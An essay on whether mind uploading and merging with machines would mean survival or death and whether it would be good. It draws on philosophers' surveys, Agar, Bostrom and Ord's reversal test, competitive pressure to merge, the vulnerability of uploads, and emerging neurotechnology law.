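Professional philosophers answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" in the 2020 PhilPapers survey (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 54 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27 per cent survival. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question was too unclear or had no definite answer.

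| Question in the 2020 survey | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Death 54 per cent, survival 27 |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter | Death 40 per cent, survival 35 |
| What personal identity consists in | Psychological 44 per cent, biological 19, some further fact 15 |

Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter. The teletransporter also destroys the original, but it builds a new living brain, so the difference may reflect doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. Far more philosophers supported the psychological view than thought they would survive an upload, so a fair number probably hold the view most favourable to uploading and still expect it to kill them. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, 67 per cent of those who held the psychological view thought they would survive the teletransporter and 22 per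 cent did not.

The uploading question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or whether the emulation is conscious. Someone who thinks computers aren't conscious and someone who thinks a conscious copy would be a different person would both answer "death". Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. The organisers assigned the uploading question to a sixth of them at random, and others could choose to answer it, so philosophers interested in the subject may be overrepresented in the result.

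A reader with no firm view could reasonably start from about a one in three chance that a person would survive uploading, though the two-to-one split among experts doesn't establish that probability. In Agar's wager, that reader would refuse to upload unless the new life promised to be worth at least three times as much as the one they already had.

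## Would merging be good, and could people refuse it?

Even if implants and uploading both work, and the resulting mind is conscious and still that of the person who asked for it, the new life might be worse than the old one. People who thought so might also find it hard to refuse.

Merging with machines could have several benefits. An uploaded person with a backup could live for centuries. A merged person might understand things that no biological brain can. If merged people kept up with superintelligent machines even partly, humans would have some say in a future that the machines would otherwise decide.

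In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, small-brained relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and we may be just as bad at guessing what greater minds would enjoy. It also could not have foreseen nuclear weapons, and Australopithecus is now extinct, so none of them enjoy the benefits of human intelligence.

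Even if humans have a share in the future, they might not keep it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which unchecked competition gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about, while intelligent and complex organisations continue to flourish.

### Would you want less intelligence?

Many people think a general rise in intelligence would do more harm than good, even if it were medically safe, because people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. In the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised for this view, people who hold it have to say whether a general fall in intelligence would be an improvement, and hardly anyone says it would. Benson-Tilsen applied the test to the danger from AI.

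Let W(x) be how well things go when average intelligence is x. Someone who thinks a small change of size d would be bad in either direction is claiming that

W(x − d) < W(x) and W(x + d) < W(x)

In other words, the claim is that we are already on a peak, where a change in either direction would make things worse. Most places in a hilly landscape are on a slope, so this would be quite a coincidence, and anyone who claims it should explain why it is so. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever we already have. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of each group preferred its own combination of price and reliability, and only about 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

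There is sometimes a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. The human heart has probably evolved to about the right size, and making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord argue that neither kind of reason applies to intelligence. Modern life makes new demands on the mind, and evolution did not select for happiness. If people became more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their lessons only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

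They also offer a "double reversal test", here with invented numbers:

1. A poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's IQ by 10 points.
2. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises IQ by 10 points. Everyone takes it, and the average stays at 100.
3. Years later the poison starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, the average will rise to 110.
4. Should the government add more poison to keep it at 100?

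That would be absurd. But if 110 is better than 100 at step 4, it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a bad idea if there had been no poison.

I find the reversal test convincing for a change of 10 IQ points, but much weaker for merging. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it gives a less definite answer about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Someone who multiplied their intelligence a thousandfold might go far past it. The test also needs something that comes in degrees, such as memory or speed, and having a body hardly does.

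### Agar's defence of human limits

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose wager about uploading was based on the risk of death, also thinks radical enhancement would be bad for people even if it succeeded. In *Thoughts about our species’ future* (2010), he defines it as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years. The article summarises arguments from his book *Humanity’s End*, which responds to Kurzweil, Bostrom and others. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range.

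His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. The objective ideal, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) attributes to Kurzweil and the transhumanist Max More, is that a bigger improvement is worth more. Agar favors an anthropocentric ideal, under which people should value an improvement by human standards, so a smaller one can be worth more than a larger one.

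*Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014) explains Agar's reasoning. An activity has external goods, such as a prize or a cure for a disease, which people could also get in other ways, and internal goods, which come only from doing it. Agar thinks external goods keep growing with ability, while internal goods grow up to a point and then decline. We value other people's experiences partly by drawing on our own to imagine them. Anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what it is like to be Lionel Messi, but nobody can imagine being a robot that plays a hundred times better.

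Agar gives the example of a chess player with Deep Blue on a chip in her brain. She could examine 200 million positions a second, but she would miss out on developing her talent over years, as Kasparov did. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that people clever enough to find our problems boring could presumably find harder ones. It also asks whether a modern computer would have made Descartes's mathematical genius any less valuable.

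Those are good replies about chess and mathematics, but Agar's worry about personal ties is harder to answer. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster than his sister would wait nearly three hours, by his own sense of time, for a reply that took her ten seconds. He could slow himself down to have dinner with her, but for a three-hour dinner he would give up about four months of thinking at his usual speed, and he might not do it often. If she merged too, they could talk normally, so people would have a reason to merge simply because their families had.

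### Dignity and equality

Some critics think enhancement is wrong even if it makes people happier. Three of the best known wrote mainly about biotechnology in the early 2000s.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued that we take life seriously partly because we know we will die. In its 2004 report, *Beyond Therapy*, the council suggested that a life with its end "out of sight and mind" might be worth less, but added that it didn't want lives to be shorter than they are now. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council therefore needs to explain why the present maximum should be about right. Kass could say that a life needs an end but not at any exact age, which would be a reason against living forever but only a weak one against living to 300.

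Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights are based on a shared human nature, and that changing it could destroy that basis. An obvious reply is that people already differ enormously in ability and still have the same rights. Rights might instead depend on being able to think and feel, which merged people could still do.

Agar fears that enhancement might undermine equality by giving some people a higher moral status than the rest of us. We think it permissible to kill an animal in an experiment that could cure a human disease. Enhanced people might have such superior moral insight that they counted as "post-persons", and they could then use the same reasoning to sacrifice ordinary people. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that post-persons might instead agree with Peter Singer that we badly underrate animals, and so treat us better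 than we treat animals. That is possible, but ordinary people would be in danger even if the enhanced had no moral insight and merely believed that they mattered more.

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature*, objected to parents choosing their children's genes. He thought a child designed this way might not be able to see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of her designers. Bostrom and Ord point out that parents already influence their children heavily, and ask whether less influence would be better. But Habermas thinks a teenager can challenge her upbringing in a way she can't challenge her genes. His objection applies fully to a copied mind that somebody else has edited, but not to an adult who chooses an implant.

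### Wanting different things afterwards

People usually enhance themselves for the sake of something they already care about. A woman might merge with a machine because she loves music and wants to hear more in it. To earn a living among faster minds, she might then edit out whatever distracts her from work. She could eventually stop caring about music and, by her new standards, consider the operation a great success.

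Agar calls a change transformative if it alters how someone evaluates a wide range of their experiences, beliefs and achievements. His example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories intact. The victims feel much better without love or ambition and want everyone else to join them. McBain points out that many such changes are "rationally irreversible", because someone who made a mistake by changing may no longer be able to recognize it. So the approval of people who have merged is weak evidence that merging is good.

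One can reply, as with the doubts about identity, that growing up does the same thing. A six-year-old who heard what adults do all day would probably refuse to grow up. Bostrom and Ord use this comparison to suggest that it could be good for adults to keep growing, even into rather different people. But the child's parents have been both children and adults, and they want her to grow up for her own sake. Nobody has yet experienced life both before and after merging, and a company that sells it may want people to merge for its own reasons.

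An upload would have an unusual safeguard, because she could save a copy of herself before each large edit to her mind. She could later run the copy and ask what it thought of the person she had become. If the copy was horrified, she could reverse the edit, provided she still cared about the copy's opinion. But the copy would be a conscious person too, and somebody would have to decide what happened to it afterwards.

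### If everyone else merges

Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, defend "morphological freedom", each person's right to modify their body or to refuse. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, doubts that people would have a real choice. He argues that competition under advanced capitalism would leave little room for different ways of living, an outcome he calls "Transcendent Conformity".

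This could happen without anyone being forced. Suppose Ann and Ben are lawyers who compete for clients. If neither merges, each has a life worth 10. Merging lowers the value of a lawyer's life by 2, because of the surgery and whatever else they lose, but a merged lawyer takes clients worth 3 from an unmerged one.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays as she is | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 7, Ben 11 |
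| Ann merges | Ann 11, Ben 7 | Ann 8, Ben 8 |

If Ben stays as he is, Ann gets 11 by merging and 10 by not merging. If Ben merges, she gets 8 by merging and 7 by not merging. She does better by merging in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. So both merge and end up with 8, although each would have had 10 if neither had merged. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The table stops applying if any of its assumptions fails:

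- Merging may be good in itself. If it also gave each of them better health worth 3, both would have 11 after merging and neither would regret it. Some critics of enhancement assume that all the gains cancel out. One of them, Søren Holm, asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. But some gains do not depend on rank, and a cure for cancer is no less useful to a patient because other patients have it too.
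- Merging may bring no advantage. If clients prefer a machine with no human part, a merged lawyer wins nothing from an unmerged one, and merging only costs 2.
- Ann and Ben may be able to make an agreement and check that both keep it. Sports bodies do this with drug tests, though some athletes cheat. It would be much harder between countries, and Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating what we value.
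- Someone may dislike merging enough to accept the loss. If it cost Ann 4 instead of 2, she would refuse whatever Ben did, and would have 7 if he merged.

The Amish, who reject much modern technology, show that a minority can live with such a loss for generations. But they have their own farms and businesses, and neighbours who leave them alone. A single parent with rent to pay would find it harder. Another review, Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement*, objects that Agar assumes a world where people are well off enough to decide for themselves.

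Others may want to merge but be unable to afford it. An article in The Conversation argues that if radical enhancement develops under anything like today's conditions, it will probably make inequality much worse. Bostrom and Ord reply to this objection by asking whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and whether nobody should have received expensive AIDS drugs until everyone could. Their reply is strong when the advantage is small or soon spreads, but weaker if the first people to merge could use their lead to stop others from catching up.

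Agar adds that somebody has to be the first to test these technologies. He expects that few healthy, well-off young people would risk their lives in trials of radical life extension, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to take part. Uploading trials could perhaps rely on volunteers who were about to die anyway, but trials of implants for healthy people couldn't.

### Living on someone else's computer

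A person with an implant already depends on the company that made it. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had a device in her brain that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel it was part of her. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, even though she and her husband offered to mortgage their house to keep it. An upload would depend on a company to exist at all, and the company could switch her off if she fell behind on her payments.

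Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the moral problems that emulations would raise for animals as well as people. Gizmodo's report on a talk he gave lists several dangers that people with bodies do not face. Thieves could copy a mind and sell bootleg versions. An owner could edit someone or erase them instantly. Companies might dispute who owned the scan of a person's brain.

Editing may be the worst of these. An employer who wanted a loyal worker could edit an upload to love the job. Courts usually rely on victims to complain, but the upload would sincerely say that she was happy and didn't want to be changed back.

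Neglect would be more dangerous for an upload running faster than real time. If a technician left an upload running alone at a thousand times normal speed over a sixty-hour weekend, the upload would experience almost seven years of solitary confinement. Gizmodo's report also raises the question of whether an emulation should have a right to run in real time, so that it could take part in ordinary society.

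The law has no settled way to count copies. *Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about Sandberg's paper, raises the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version of a person and leaves others running. Deleting a copy that separated from the others a second ago seems to lose very little, but deleting one that separated ten years ago and has since had a child looks a lot like murder.

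Some harm might come before the first successful upload. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing the technology. Engineers would probably run many faulty versions of a brain before one worked, and some might be confused or in pain. Sandberg's rule, as BioEdge reports it, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, so an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse. Metzinger (2013) states a related principle, that nobody should aim to create suffering in artificial systems.

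Such rules would be easy to break in private, since someone with a stolen copy of an upload could torture it on a computer in a locked room. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski treats the vulnerability of uploads mainly as a problem of designing institutions, and he seems right that good intentions would not be enough. Uploads would have some protections that biological people lack, though. A murdered upload could be restored from a backup if the murderer did not control it, and uploads could perhaps switch off pain.

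### What the public wants and what the law protects

The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 13 per cent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad idea, and the rest were unsure. About 20 per cent said they would want such a chip themselves, and 78 per cent would not.

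In a 2016 Pew survey of 4,726 American adults, 32 per cent wanted a chip that improved their concentration and thinking. Pew changed the wording for its 2021 survey, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence that enthusiasm fell. Pew also ran the 2021 survey a year before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before Neuralink's first human implant, and did not ask about keeping up with superintelligent machines.

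The 2021 survey also asked about editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease. Nearly three quarters of respondents expected most parents to feel pressure to do it if it became common, which is something like the problem in Ann and Ben's table. The 78 per cent who said no in a survey are therefore a poor guide to how many would say no once their colleagues had chips.

Laws about the brain have so far mostly dealt with data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. In 2024, Colorado and California added brain data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover.

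These laws could harm uploaded people. Deleting Girardi's data protected him because the data was only a recording. If a company held an uploaded person, carrying out an order to delete the data would kill them.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the first global recommendation on neurotechnology at a meeting in Samarkand (Smedley, 2025). It is not legally binding. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it says states should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on individuals to use neurotechnology for enhancement, and ban enhancements that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. A guide by three national commissions for UNESCO adds that workers must actively opt in and be free to opt out at any time, and that healthy children should not use the technology to improve their performance.

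These rules would stop a law firm from ordering Ann to get an implant, or from hinting that she should. They would help her much less if Ben merges and wins her clients, because nobody would have pressured her in a way a court could easily identify. To protect her, the state would have to ban the implant for both of them, limit what merged people could do at work, or make losing clients less costly.

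### Staying human among the machines, or not building them

People could also live beside superior machines without merging. If the machines were trustworthy, they could still provide many of the benefits of merging, such as curing diseases, slowing ageing and explaining as much of their science as a human brain can understand. People would keep their families and values, and could still merge later. They would miss ideas too complex for a human brain and probably lose much of their influence. That seems a reasonable trade for most people, but it depends on the machines, or whoever controls them, continuing to treat people well.

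Not building the machines would avoid that dependence and remove the most urgent reason to merge. It would also delay any cures the machines might have found, while roughly 60 million people die each year. How much the delay matters depends on how many of those people the machines would have saved and how likely the machines were to kill everyone instead. Bostrom and Ord's test is also useful for judging the speed of AI development. Anyone who thinks that both slowing it down and speeding it up would be bad should be able to explain why the present speed is about right.

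A halt would not stop people from putting pressure on one another, since Ann and Ben could still compete through genetic enhancement or implants. But it might be easier to enforce than a ban on merging, because regulators would only have to control a few large training runs rather than what billions of people did to their own brains.
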